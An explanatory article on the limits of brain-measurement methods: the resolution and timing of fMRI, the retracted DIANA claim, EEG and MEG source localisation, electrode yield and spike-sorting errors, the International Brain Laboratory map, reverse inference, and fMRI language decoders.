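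The dark line itself might have created the peak, because researchers usually express a response as a percentage of the baseline signal, and a dip in the baseline can make an ordinary response look larger. Knudsen and colleagues therefore looked at the neighbouring area V2, which has no comparable dip. They again found a peak in the middle of the cortex, which supports a neural origin, but the data came from only one participant.

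At this scale, small alignment errors can erase the result. Shifting the estimated layers by about a quarter of a millimetre in opposite directions in different slices changed the profile significantly. In another test, the team deliberately misplaced the lower boundary of the cortex, and the peak appeared to lie in the deep layers. Without the stria as a guide, a researcher could have mistaken visual input for feedback. One participant moved more than 2 mm during two of the runs, and the expected peak did not appear in those runs.

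Knudsen and colleagues expect smaller voxels to reduce the blur itself, because the magnetic field around a large surface vein varies less within each voxel. The signal in their data still increased towards the surface, though. The readout also added blur in one direction, making the true resolution coarser than 0.35 mm. Noise removal probably adds little blur. *Evaluating increases in sensitivity from NORDIC for diverse fMRI acquisition strategies* found that the method Knudsen and colleagues used increased smoothness by an average of 3.7%, though in voxels of 0.8 to 2 mm. Layer IV is also one of the thickest layers. Layer I is only about a tenth of a millimetre thick, and most of the cortex has no landmark as clear as the stria.

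Finer images also cover less of the brain and take longer to acquire. The 0.35 mm images covered a slab 14 mm thick and took almost five seconds each. At 0.5 mm, *Functional MRI of the Human Hippocampus at 10.5T* covered the hippocampus and parts of the nearby cortex. The first whole-brain human fMRI at 11.7 tesla, reported by Obriot, Amor and colleagues (2026) in *Human fMRI at 11.7T*, used 1.2 mm voxels and took about two seconds per image.

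### What fast scans can recover

The blood response to a brief event starts after about a second. Siero, Ramsey and colleagues (2013) found an onset at about 1.25 seconds using quarter-second stimuli (*BOLD Specificity and Dynamics Evaluated in Humans at 7 T*). The signal sometimes dips slightly before rising to its peak, and afterwards falls below its starting level for about ten seconds (*Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*). The main peak is about three seconds wide. Faster scanning samples the response more often but doesn't shorten it.

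The fMRI signal can evidently carry faster changes than the width of its response suggests. *Detectability and cortical depth dependence of stimulus-driven high-frequency BOLD oscillations* detected responses to stimulation that rose and fell every two seconds. If a bell curve three seconds wide blurred neural activity at that rate, only about 0.03% of the variation should remain, according to a rough estimate using the formula for spatial blur. But real responses are not bell curves, and those to fast stimuli are larger than simple models predict.

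Imaging the early part of the response can also reduce spatial blur, because the oxygen change takes time to reach the large veins. Shmuel and colleagues measured a blur of 1.52 mm during the third second of stimulation and 2.42 mm from the fifth second on. Surface veins contributed relatively less at the two-second rhythm than at slower ones.

Researchers can also time a slow response more precisely than its width. If two regions have identical blood responses and one becomes active 300 milliseconds after the other, the later region's whole curve shifts by 300 milliseconds, and enough averaging will reveal the shift. Fast fMRI can use such shifts to track sequences of activity only a few hundred milliseconds apart, as The Transmitter describes.

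Blood vessels respond at different speeds in different regions, so a scan can show the wrong order of activity. If region A fires 300 milliseconds before region B, but A's vessels respond 500 milliseconds more slowly, the scan will show B leading by 200 milliseconds. Experimenters can partly get around this by comparing two tasks in the same regions. If the gap between A and B changes by 300 milliseconds from one task to the other, fixed differences in their vessels can't explain the change. Detecting small shifts takes a lot of data, though. Choi and colleagues (2024), in *No replication of direct neuronal activity related (DIANA) fMRI in anesthetized mice*, consider it feasible to infer the order of neural events from when blood responses begin, given very strong magnets and extensive averaging, but possibly not with current human scanners.

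### The claim of millisecond MRI

An MRI signal that came directly from neurons would avoid the blood delay. In 2022, a team led by Jang-Yeon Park at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea reported one in *Science*, using a method they called DIANA, for "direct imaging of neuronal activity". In anaesthetised mice, they saw a signal peak in the cortex 25 milliseconds after an electric shock to the whisker pad. An earlier peak in the thalamus, the usual route to the cortex, made the finding look especially convincing.

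DIANA gained speed by collecting one line of the image at a time. The experimenters gave a shock, measured the same line every few milliseconds, then gave another shock and measured the next line. The final film therefore combined many repetitions and was accurate only if nothing else changed between them. Wilson, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried this type of scan on people looking at a blank screen and found fluctuations that could easily be mistaken for responses to a stimulus (*Limitations of 2-dimensional line-scan MRI for directly measuring neural activity*).

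Other groups soon tried to repeat the result, and The Transmitter's *Two studies fail to replicate 'holy grail' DIANA fMRI method* (2024) describes two attempts. Alan Jasanoff and Valerie Doan Phi Van at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stimulated rats' hind limbs and found a peak after 18 milliseconds, but the peak remained when they switched off the stimulation cable. A pulse meant to synchronise the scanner with the stimulus had delayed data collection by 10 microseconds, enough to disturb the magnetisation and produce a false response. The peak disappeared when they corrected the timing.

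Choi and colleagues followed the original protocol closely in mice, with a stronger magnet, and found no signal even after averaging 1,050 trials. They could create one by discarding the 10% of trials that least matched a peak at 25 milliseconds. The same procedure worked equally well for an arbitrary peak at 35 milliseconds. If the match scores of pure noise follow a bell curve, removing the lowest tenth raises their average by about 0.2 standard deviations. With 945 trials left, chance alone would typically move the average by only about 0.03 standard deviations, so the false signal looks highly significant. Park had averaged 40 selected trials out of the 48 to 98 he collected from each mouse. He denied cherry-picking and later switched to averaging every trial.

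In *No observation of DIANA signals in rats at 7.0 and 17.2 Tesla*, Cloos, Selingue and colleagues (2024) also found no signal, even with visual stimulation, for which the original data suggested an effect three times as large. Park's team retracted the *Science* paper in 2025 because a reanalysis did not robustly support its conclusions. According to The Transmitter's *Authors retract Science paper on controversial fMRI method*, the team still doubts that coincidence alone explains the sequence from thalamus to cortex. But their newer data show signal changes across the whole brain at various times, which a small shock to the whiskers shouldn't produce. Known artefacts are about the right size to explain the signal, and several replications have failed, so there is little reason to think that DIANA detected neuronal activity.

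### EEG and MEG

EEG measures small voltages with electrodes on the scalp, and MEG measures the accompanying magnetic fields with sensors around the head. Both signals come mainly from synaptic currents in large groups of pyramidal cells that lie side by side and are active together. The fields reach the sensors almost instantly, so both methods can track changes from one millisecond to the next.

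Locating the source is much harder. Suppose that an MEG helmet has 300 sensors and a model of the cortex has 10,000 places where a current could flow. If s lists the strengths of the currents and b the sensor readings, then

b = L × s

where L describes how strongly each current affects each sensor. That is 300 equations for 10,000 unknowns. At least 9,700 independent patterns of current produce no reading at all, and adding any of them to s leaves b unchanged. For example, equal currents on the facing walls of a fold in the cortex point in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

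Adding sensors improves estimates of where brain activity occurs only up to a point. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz showed in 1853 that different currents inside a conductor can produce identical voltages everywhere on its surface, so even perfect readings at every point on the scalp would not identify a single source pattern. To choose one, researchers add assumptions, such as that the total current is as small as possible or that only a few places are active. The location they report depends partly on which assumptions they use.

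MEG can locate activity somewhat better than EEG because the skull smears voltages much more than magnetic fields. But MEG hardly detects currents that point straight towards or away from the scalp, which EEG does pick up. Many laboratories also combine EEG with fMRI. *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* contrasts EEG's millisecond timing with fMRI's three-dimensional map, which EEG cannot provide. The map can narrow down where the electrical signal might have come from.

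Combining EEG with fMRI works best when both methods detect the same neurons, which they often don't. The strength of the EEG signal depends heavily on synchrony. The signals of 10,000 synchronised cells add up fully, but those of cells firing at random mostly cancel, so it would take about 100 million of them to produce a signal of the same size. fMRI tracks blood flow, which depends much more on the cells' total energy use. A small synchronised group may therefore dominate the EEG and barely appear on the fMRI map, while a large unsynchronised population may show up strongly on the map and barely appear in the EEG.

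## How many neurons can electrodes record, and which do they miss?

Unlike the sensors used for EEG and MEG, an electrode inside the brain can come within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a neuron and record its individual spikes. But the signal fades so quickly with distance that each electrode detects spikes only from a tiny volume of tissue around it, and researchers have to work out which neuron produced each spike.

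### How a spike reaches an electrode

When a neuron fires, positive ions rush into its cell body and leave the fluid just outside briefly negative. An electrode there records this as a dip in voltage. The voltage inside the cell swings by about 100 millivolts, but Marblestone and colleagues put the dip right outside it at only 0.1 to 1 millivolt. Farther away, it shrinks roughly as

V(r) = V₀ × exp(−r/r₀)

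where r is the distance from the cell's surface, V₀ is the size of the dip next to the cell, and r₀ is the distance over which it falls to 37% of its size. Measurements in salamander retina and cat cortex both gave about 28 micrometres for r₀.

Noise limits how far away an electrode can detect a neuron. Heat in the electrode produces random fluctuations of about 9 microvolts, and the activity of other neurons raises the total to 10 or 20 microvolts or more. The strongest spikes are therefore at most about 100 times larger than the noise, and they fall to the noise level at a distance of 28 × ln 100, or about 130 micrometres. This agrees fairly well with experiments, in which recordings with silicon probes found few neurons beyond 100 micrometres and none beyond 160.

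An electrode in mouse cortex that detects spikes up to 130 micrometres away has about 800 neurons within range. Cutting the noise tenfold would extend that range only to about 190 micrometres, because the signal decays exponentially with distance. It would also bring more neurons into the same voltage trace, where their spikes would be harder to tell apart.

### How spike sorting works

Software first removes slow signals, including the local field potential. *A robust spike sorting method*, for example, keeps frequencies between 300 and 3,000 hertz and counts a spike whenever the voltage passes four times the estimated noise. It estimates the noise by dividing the median absolute voltage by 0.6745, which gives the standard deviation if the noise follows a bell curve. It uses the median because large spikes barely change it, whereas they would inflate a standard deviation calculated the ordinary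 way. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* uses a high threshold to find a spike on one site and a lower one to find the same spike on neighbouring sites.

The software then groups spikes that look alike. Two neurons may produce dips of nearly the same shape, but if they lie at different points along a silicon probe, their spikes will be largest at different recording sites. Each group, called a unit, may contain all the spikes of one neuron, only some of them, or a mixture from several neurons.

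One check uses the refractory period, the couple of milliseconds after a spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. If a unit contains two spikes one millisecond apart, they almost certainly came from different cells. But a low number of such violations is weaker evidence of a clean unit than it seems. Suppose that a share f of a unit's spikes comes from one other neuron, that the two fire independently, and that the unit's overall rate is R. With a refractory period τ, the share of intervals that are impossibly short is about

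2 × τ × R × f × (1 − f)

Suppose a unit fires 5 spikes a second and has a refractory period of 2 milliseconds. If 10% of its spikes come from other neurons, only 0.18% of the intervals between spikes are violations, meaning they are shorter than the refractory period. If half come from other neurons, the figure is 0.5%. Laboratories commonly rely on violations to judge accuracy, but *Assessing Cross-Contamination in Spike-Sorted Electrophysiology Data* calls the relationship between the two complex and poorly understood. Counting violations also can't show how many of a neuron's spikes are missing.

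Drift, the slight movement of the brain against the electrodes, causes further errors. If r₀ is 28 micrometres, a shift of 10 micrometres away from a neuron makes its recorded spikes 30% smaller. The software could then mistake one neuron for two. Sorters for silicon probes estimate the movement from how the whole pattern of spikes slides along the recording sites, then shift the pattern back.

### How often sorting goes wrong

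To measure the errors, researchers place a second electrode in or against one of the neurons to record when it really fired. They count the spikes that the sorter missed and those it wrongly assigned to that neuron. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* gathered 145 such paired recordings from existing work and added 29 from awake mice. Error rates from different papers are not always comparable, because they define a correct match differently. *Consensus-Based Sorting of Neuronal Spike Waveforms* accepts a sorted spike within a 2-millisecond window around the real one, while *A robust spike sorting method* allows a difference of 0.3 milliseconds.

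An early test of spike sorting, published by Harris and colleagues in 2000, used bundles of four wires in the rat hippocampus. People sorting the spikes by hand typically made errors of 0 to 30%, depending on the cell and their experience. A semi-automatic method reduced this to 0 to 8%. These figures are for single cells that the experimenters also recorded with a second electrode, so they don't give an error rate for a whole recording.

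Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth*, made paired recordings in awake mice and concluded that the usual benchmarks probably overestimate the accuracy of spike sorting. The sorters tended to miss spikes when a neuron fired a rapid burst while its neighbours were also firing. Most of the missed spikes were assigned to other, impure units. About half of the false spikes probably came from overlapping spikes that the software separated wrongly.

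Overlaps are common even without bursts. If ten neurons near an electrode each fire five times a second, independently, about one spike in six will begin within 2 milliseconds of another. Averaging over more data won't remove the resulting errors, because they depend on what neighbouring cells are doing. Saccomano and colleagues point out that these errors can look like timing relationships between neurons, which researchers often interpret as signs of a connection. The results also depend on the sorting software. A developer of Neuropixels announced a talk at Stanford that would show the "frequent alarmingly divergent results" of different sorting algorithms.

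### Electrodes are not neurons

The number of electrodes on a device is a poor guide to the number of neurons it records. Many devices can read only some of their electrodes at once. Several electrodes may pick up the same neuron, and others may pick up none.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually good figures on yield because 12 laboratories used the same silicon probes and sorting software. Nearly all the recordings used first-generation Neuropixels, which record on 384 channels. Each insertion gave an average of 889 units, of which 108 passed the tests for a well-isolated neuron. That is 2.3 units per channel, and about one well-isolated neuron for every three or four channels.

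The table sets developers' specifications beside the neurons obtained.

| Device | Sites | Channels read at once | Spacing | Neurons obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah array | 100 needles, usually 96 connected | 96 | 400 µm | About one per electrode on average |
| Neuropixels 1.0 | 960 | 384 | 20 µm along the shank | 889 units, 108 of them well isolated |
| Neuropixels 2.0, four shanks | 5,120 | 384 | 15 µm along the shank | Hundreds |
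| Neuralink N1 (human implant) | 1,024 on 64 flexible threads | 1,024 | Varies with where the threads go | Often counts spikes per electrode without sorting |
| BISC (surface implant, 2025) | 65,536 | 1,024 | Under 30 µm | Summed signals, not single neurons |

*Double Electrode Experiments Reveal the Processes Occurring at PEDOT-Coated Neural Electrode Arrays* describes the Utah array as a 10 by 10 grid of silicon needles. The needles are so far apart that two of them almost never detect the same neuron. The sites on a Neuropixels shank are close enough that several usually detect each neuron, which makes it easier to work out which neuron produced each spike. The second generation of Neuropixels has over five times as many sites as the first but the same number of channels. This lets experimenters choose which part of the tissue to record from without moving the shank, but they can't record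 from all of it at once.

BISC, a wireless implant from Columbia University and its partners, has the most sites in the table. But it lies on the surface of the brain, above an outer layer of cortex that contains few cell bodies. If the nearest large neuron is a tenth of a millimetre below the implant, only about 3% of its signal remains, so a half-millivolt spike shrinks to 14 microvolts, about the size of the noise. *From Neurons to Cognition* states that the surface electrodes used in patients cannot record individual neurons. Finer arrays may sometimes pick up a single shallow neuron, but they mainly record the summed signals of many cells.

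Dense flat arrays work much better on an isolated retina, where the cells lie directly against the electrodes. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* reports spikes on 34,187 electrodes at once in a piece of mouse retina. Each neuron's spikes appeared on several neighbouring electrodes, so the number of neurons recorded was smaller.

### The brain-wide map

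Angelaki and colleagues belong to the International Brain Laboratory (IBL), which set out to record almost the entire mouse brain during a single task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn and heard a burst of noise, followed by a short wait, after a wrong one. The patch was sometimes faint or missing altogether. For a while it appeared on one side in 80% of trials, then mostly on the other, so a mouse could do better than chance by guessing from recent trials.

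The International Brain Laboratory inserted silicon probes 699 times in 139 mice, following a grid over one side of the brain. The probes covered 279 areas, which make up 95% of the mouse brain's volume, according to its *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025). The grid avoids a common bias in older studies, which mostly recorded where researchers expected to find something.

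The sorted recordings contained 621,733 units, some of which were mixtures of several cells, according to the paper's main text. The abstract calls all of them neurons, and one IBL member speaks in the announcement of "over 650,000 individual neurons". Only 75,708 units (12%) met the criteria for being well isolated, which were spikes larger than 50 microvolts, few violations of the refractory period, and no sign that many of the unit's smaller spikes had been lost in the noise.

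All the units together would amount to 0.8% of the 75 million neurons in a single mouse brain, and the well-isolated neurons to 0.1%.

For their main analyses, Angelaki and colleagues used 201 regions with enough well-isolated neurons. The table shows how many regions had a significant signal in each of three kinds of analysis.

| Signal | Decoding from a group of neurons | Single neurons, other variables held fixed | Average activity of all pooled neurons |
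|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the stimulus | 40 | 19 | 104 |
| Coming choice | 172 | 120 | 115 |
| Reward or error | 198 | 193 | 200 |
| Wheel speed | 163 | Not tested | Not tested |

The columns differ partly because the mice usually chose correctly, so a region that is active before a right turn will also tend to be active after a stimulus on the right. The decoding analysis did not separate choice from stimulus. The single-neuron analysis separated them by comparing trials that differed in only one variable, but it can miss weak signals spread across many neurons. Pooling all the neurons from a region makes those signals easier to detect.

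The stimulus signal appeared first in the visual thalamus, after about 34 milliseconds, and then in the primary visual cortex, after 42. It took 100 milliseconds or more to reach parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, where it built up gradually. Only 0.5% of all neurons distinguished left from right stimuli once the other variables were held fixed, and no region had much more than 10%. These figures may understate the response, since many of the recorded visual neurons may respond to parts of the visual field where the stimulus never appeared.

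Signals for the coming choice were much more widespread, and often strongest in the hindbrain, midbrain and thalamus. About 4% of neurons carried one in the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. Signals for reward appeared almost everywhere, but Angelaki and colleagues suspect that many reflect licking at the water spout. After a reward, activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the licks. Movement also had wide effects, and wheel speed could be decoded from 81% of regions.

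These results show where the signals occur but don't establish that each region uses them. The International Brain Laboratory also estimates that only about 5% of the variability in the activity was related to the task.

### Why a pooled map is not a simultaneous recording

The IBL teams used at most two silicon probes at a time. Across 459 sessions, they recorded an average of 1,354 units per session, of which 165 were well-isolated neurons. Counting only the well-isolated neurons, they were following about one in every 450,000 of the mouse's neurons at a time.

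Pooling works well for finding out what a region's neurons do on average. If a neuron in one mouse fires before right turns and a neuron in another mouse does the same, the map can show both. But if the first neuron fires weakly on a trial when its mouse hesitates, nobody can know whether the second would also have fired weakly, because it was in a different brain on a different day. Even if trials in the two sessions had the same stimulus and choice, the mice could have differed in arousal, posture or strategy. Some mice turned the wheel with both front paws and some with one.

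If every session had recorded the same number of neurons, only about one in 460 of the possible pairs among the 75,708 neurons would have been recorded together. For the other pairs, the data can't show whether one neuron reliably fired just before the other. Angelaki and colleagues looked for such relationships only between regions recorded at the same time.

### Which neurons are missing

The neurons that pass these tests aren't a random sample, even when the recording sites are chosen on a grid. Spikes that measure 1 millivolt at a cell's surface stay above IBL's 50-microvolt limit up to 84 micrometres away, while spikes of 0.1 millivolts do so only up to 19 micrometres. An electrode can therefore detect the stronger cell within a volume dozens of times larger. Large neurons generally produce stronger signals outside the cell, so they tend to be overrepresented.

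The cerebellum's granule cells, which Marblestone and colleagues estimate make up half of the brain's neurons, are tiny and tightly packed. Angelaki and colleagues warn that spike sorting may be harder in dense tissue, and the well-isolated neurons in their map probably include few granule cells.

Inactive neurons are even harder to find, because software can't detect a cell that doesn't fire. Marblestone and colleagues count a neuron as effectively silent if it fires less than once every ten seconds, which gives fewer than 360 spikes an hour among the many thousands from its neighbours. A neuron that fired once every 100 seconds would give 36, which a sorter could easily assign to the wrong unit. The test for impossibly short intervals between spikes is also nearly useless at such low rates, because the expected number of violations falls with the firing rate.

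Electrodes miss most of the neurons near them. The 384 channels of a first-generation Neuropixels probe, read in one block, span 3.84 millimetres. At the density of mouse cortex, about 11,000 neurons lie within 100 micrometres of that stretch. The average International Brain Laboratory (IBL) insertion found 889 units, or 8% of that number, and 108 well-isolated neurons, or 1%. The estimate is rough because neuron density varies across the brain, but that variation is far too small to explain the gap.

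One explanation is that most neurons are nearly silent. Energy limits make this plausible, at least in the cortex. Marblestone and colleagues cite an estimate that the primate neocortex can sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, whereas other researchers have assumed about 5. They also cite studies in which a small minority of neurons fired most of the spikes. But some of the missing cells may instead fire spikes too weak to cross the detection threshold, others may have been merged into impure units, and the electrode may have damaged a few. Checking whether they are silent requires a method that identifies cells without relying on their spikes, such as microscopy.

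A neuron that is silent in one task may be important in another. If a neuron fires only in response to a particular smell, and the experiment doesn't include that smell, the recording will probably miss that neuron. The active cells may then make the region look more devoted to the tested task than it is.

### Damage and signal loss

A Neuropixels shank inserted 4 millimetres deep takes up 0.0056 cubic millimetres. That volume of mouse cortex contains about 500 neurons and about 15 capillaries. The shank pushes many of these cells aside and injures others, although it is hard to say how many.

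The brain also reacts to a foreign object by surrounding it with scar tissue, which separates the electrodes from the neurons. In 2013, Marblestone and colleagues reported useful recordings for up to 18 months in monkeys from arrays with electrodes at their tips, but only up to 4 months in rats from silicon shanks with sites along their length. They suggest that scars form differently around the two designs. Newer silicon probes have lasted longer, and Anna Lebedeva at University College London recorded some mice for more than 300 days with Neuropixels 2.0, according to the Simons Foundation (2021). Even if a device lasts that long, researchers need to show that a unit they see in month ten is the same neuron they saw in month one.

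Flexible threads move with the brain and should irritate it less, but they can shift out of place. In the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, in 2024, some threads pulled back out of the brain in the weeks after surgery, leaving fewer working electrodes.

Because implanting electrodes requires risky surgery, nearly all recordings of single neurons in humans come from patients. Some have epilepsy and have electrodes implanted so that doctors can find where their seizures begin. Others are having a tumour removed or a stimulator put in, or are paralysed and have volunteered for a trial. Doctors choose where most electrodes go and how long they stay based on medical need, so researchers can't map a healthy human brain on a grid, as IBL did in mice. The tissue they record from may also be diseased or affected by drugs. Surgical teams have used Neuropixels in people too, usually for minutes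 during an operation.

### Growth so far

*How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. The Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, which continues the count, and *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) give the same figure. A 2021 post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, *accelerating progress in brain recording tech*, argued that the number of neurons recorded with electrodes was now doubling about every 3.5 years, but added that Stevenson's reanalysis had given somewhat longer doubling times.

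Whether the faster estimate is reasonable depends largely on what counts as a neuron. In 2013, Marblestone and colleagues put the state of the art at about 250 neurons. By 2020, according to *64-Channel Carbon Fiber Electrode Arrays for Chronic Electrophysiology*, researchers had reached about 3,000 with eight Neuropixels probes. A doubling every seven years would have given only 500. But if 12% of those 3,000 would pass IBL's tests, the number falls to about 360, which is below the old trend.

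If the number of neurons that electrodes can record doubled every seven years, starting from 3,000 in 2020, it would reach all 75 million neurons of a mouse brain around 2120. Doubling every 3.5 years would bring that date forward to around 2070.

### Could electrodes record every neuron?

Marblestone and colleagues calculated how many recording sites a whole mouse brain would need. The number depends mostly on how many neurons software can separate at each site. The last column applies their limit, that wires fill no more than 1% of the brain's volume, and assumes one 4-millimetre wire per site.

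| Neurons separated per site | Sites needed | Maximum wire diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron within reach | 130,000 | 3.2 µm |
| 100 | 750,000 | 1.3 µm |
| 10 | 7.5 million | 0.4 µm |
| 1 | 75 million | 0.13 µm |

A single electrode probably can't distinguish all 800 neurons within its range. It records one voltage trace, and noise limits how much information that trace can carry. For the more distant half of those neurons, Marblestone and colleagues calculated a limit of about 40,000 bits per second. Recording whether each neuron fired in every millisecond would take 400,000 bits per second. Compression might reduce that to 20,000, which is within the limit, but real spikes are too similar and too variable for spike-sorting software to get close to the limit. Marblestone and colleagues therefore take 100 neurons per recording site as a rough maximum and consider 10 optimistic for the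 software of the time.

*Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* also uses 100 neurons per electrode as its upper limit. At that rate, recording a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex would take about 920 electrodes, fewer than many devices already have. In practice, an electrode usually records closer to one neuron, which raises the number needed to about 92,000.

Marblestone and colleagues don't expect the volume of the wires alone to rule out a complete recording, since factories can already make wires narrower than a micrometre. But thinner wires buckle more easily when pushed into the brain. A tungsten rod 10 micrometres thick and 2 millimetres long buckles under about a thousandth of a newton, roughly the force needed to insert a 50-micrometre electrode. A rod a tenth as thick buckles under a ten-thousandth of that force. Amplifiers placed inside the brain would also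 heat it. A mouse brain can shed only about 40 milliwatts of added heat, which leaves 5 billionths of a watt for each of 7.5 million recording sites. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that electronics would have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient.

Today's silicon probes would use up the space much sooner. About 750 Neuropixels shanks, inserted 4 millimetres deep, would fill 1% of a mouse brain. At the average IBL yield, they would record about 670,000 units, of which about 81,000 would be well isolated. Even 670,000 units would be less than 1% of the brain's neurons, before allowing for any damage from so many shanks.

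Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues (2019) are more optimistic in *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron*. From estimates of the strength of materials, electrical noise, heat and the space between cells, they argue that it should be possible to record essentially every neuron in the cortex at once with rigid electrodes made from unconventional but existing materials. For the brainstem and spinal cord of moving animals, they think better flexible electrodes are essential. Nobody has yet built such a device. It would also need sorting software that can cope with bursts and overlapping spikes, which still cause systematic errors in recordings of a few hundred neurons.

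## Does a signal found in a brain area show that the area uses it?

In the brain-wide map, most of the regions tested carried signals about a mouse's coming choice, but the mouse probably doesn't need all of them to turn a wheel. A region may carry information because it uses it in a computation, passes it on, or receives a copy of what another region has already computed. These cases can look the same on an fMRI map or in a list of spikes. To distinguish them, researchers have to interfere with the region, and the results can also mislead.

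### From an active area to a mental process

Most fMRI experiments start with a mental process and look for the areas that become active. Researchers often also reason in the opposite direction. For example, they see activity in an area that earlier studies linked to fear and conclude that their participants were afraid. This is called reverse inference. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) described an "epidemic" of it and admitted that he had contributed. One of his examples is a study that found more activity in the striatum, a structure associated with reward, when mother rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

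Bayes' rule shows how much such an observation is worth:

P(fear | active) = P(active | fear) × P(fear) / [P(active | fear) × P(fear) + P(active | no fear) × P(no fear)]

Suppose that an area is active in 80% of fear tasks and 40% of other tasks, and that fear had a 50% probability before the scan. Activity in the area raises that probability to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. The activity only doubles the odds of fear, because it is twice as common in fear tasks as in other tasks. If fear had a prior probability of 10%, the same activity would raise it to just 18%.

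Poldrack used a database of 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers to estimate how strongly activity in part of Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, indicates that a comparison involves language. A 20 mm cube around that part was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 others (8%). Activity there therefore multiplies the odds that a comparison involves language by 2.3, which turns even odds into a probability of 69%. By a common convention, any factor below 3 is weak evidence. Starting from even odds is also generous, because researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes their task was not designed to engage.

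Finer localisation helps. The factor rose to 4.5 when Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 mm and fell to 1.7 when he enlarged it to 40 mm. But the database sorted tasks under broad labels such as "language" and "attention", so activity in even a very selective region would only have been evidence for one of those. Poldrack still thinks reverse inference is useful for suggesting hypotheses, especially when behaviour supports the same conclusion.

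### Information in voxel patterns

A pattern across voxels can contain more information than the region's average activity. Suppose that pictures of faces raise the signal by 1% in voxel A and 2% in voxel B, and pictures of houses do the reverse. The average is 1.5% for both, but the pattern across the two voxels distinguishes faces from houses. In a simulation, *Functional imaging and neural information coding* (2004) found that even the voxel with the largest change in signal did not necessarily have the most information about the stimulus.

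Researchers look for such patterns with a classifier. As *Canonical template tracking* explains, they train it on scans with known labels to find a boundary between the patterns for each condition, then test it on scans that were not used in training.

The classifier may do better than chance by using information that the brain does not use. Voxel boundaries come from the scanner, and no neuron receives a list of voxel values. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* notes that the amount of information in a pattern depends on the decoding method, and argues for considering how a receiver would decode the signal. Although the retina does not recognise cats, a good enough classifier could probably tell from retinal activity whether an animal was looking at a cat or a dog, because all the animal's visual information passes through the retina. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan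 and Klein (2017) argue that successful decoding is not strong evidence of what a pattern represents. They call the opposite assumption the "decoder's dictum".

Failure to decode a signal is just as ambiguous. According to *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory*, a region may hold the information in an arrangement too mixed for voxels to pick up. The same review describes a study that decoded remembered motion from a visual area, the parietal cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. The three areas are unlikely to represent the motion in the same way, but the classifier's success doesn't show how they differ.

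### Decoding continuous language

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turns fMRI scans into continuous text. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) outlines the method. A language model converts the words of a story into numbers that capture features such as their meaning, and a regression estimates how each voxel responds to those numbers, producing a model that predicts brain activity from text. To decode a new scan, the system proposes many possible word sequences, predicts the activity each would cause, and keeps the ones that best match the recording.

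The decoder produces paraphrases. When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Freeman (2023), in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*, explains that the BOLD response is so slow that more than 20 words can affect a single image. UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023) reports that about half the text closely matched the intended meaning. The decoder also worked, less precisely, when participants imagined telling a story or watched silent films.

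Tang and Huth later scored the similarity in meaning between the decoded and the real story at 15.3 standard deviations above chance, for decoders trained on ten hours of data. This rules out luck, but it doesn't show how much of the story the decoders recovered. To give a better idea of that, Suvakovic and Grant-Richards (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, report a test of an improved version of the same kind of decoder on one person with three new stories. It reached a word-overlap score of 0.200, which means that roughly one decoded word in five also appeared in the real text. The score gives no credit for synonyms, so it underrates a decoder that paraphrases.

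A fluent language model can make a decoder look better than it is. Suvakovic and Grant-Richards also built a decoder of a different design, which picked the right text out of 100 candidates 43% of the time. It did almost as well when they replaced the brain data with zeros, so nearly all of its accuracy must have come from the language model. The language model can't fully explain the Texas decoder's results, because a language model alone would have performed the same regardless of the brain data. The Texas decoder produced gibberish when the team applied it to someone it had not been trained on, and it failed to recover the story when participants silently named animals or told themselves a different story.

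Decoders that reconstruct pictures have the same weakness. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained convincing images even from randomised brain data, by generating many and keeping the best. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) traces the mistake to an old rule of thumb that treats realism as a sign of faithfulness, because a faithful reconstruction of a natural image should look realistic. This is another reverse inference, and it became much less reliable once image generators could make almost anything look realistic.

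The Texas decoder needs the person's cooperation during both training and decoding. Training originally took hours, but Tang and Huth shortened it by aligning a new person's brain responses to stories or silent films with those of two others, then reusing the others' decoders. With 70 minutes of data from the new person, performance was 9.2 standard deviations above chance using stories and 8.3 using films. Airhart (2025) puts the training time for a new user at one hour. The person still has to lie in the scanner and pay attention, though Tang warned in 2023 that better technology could change this.

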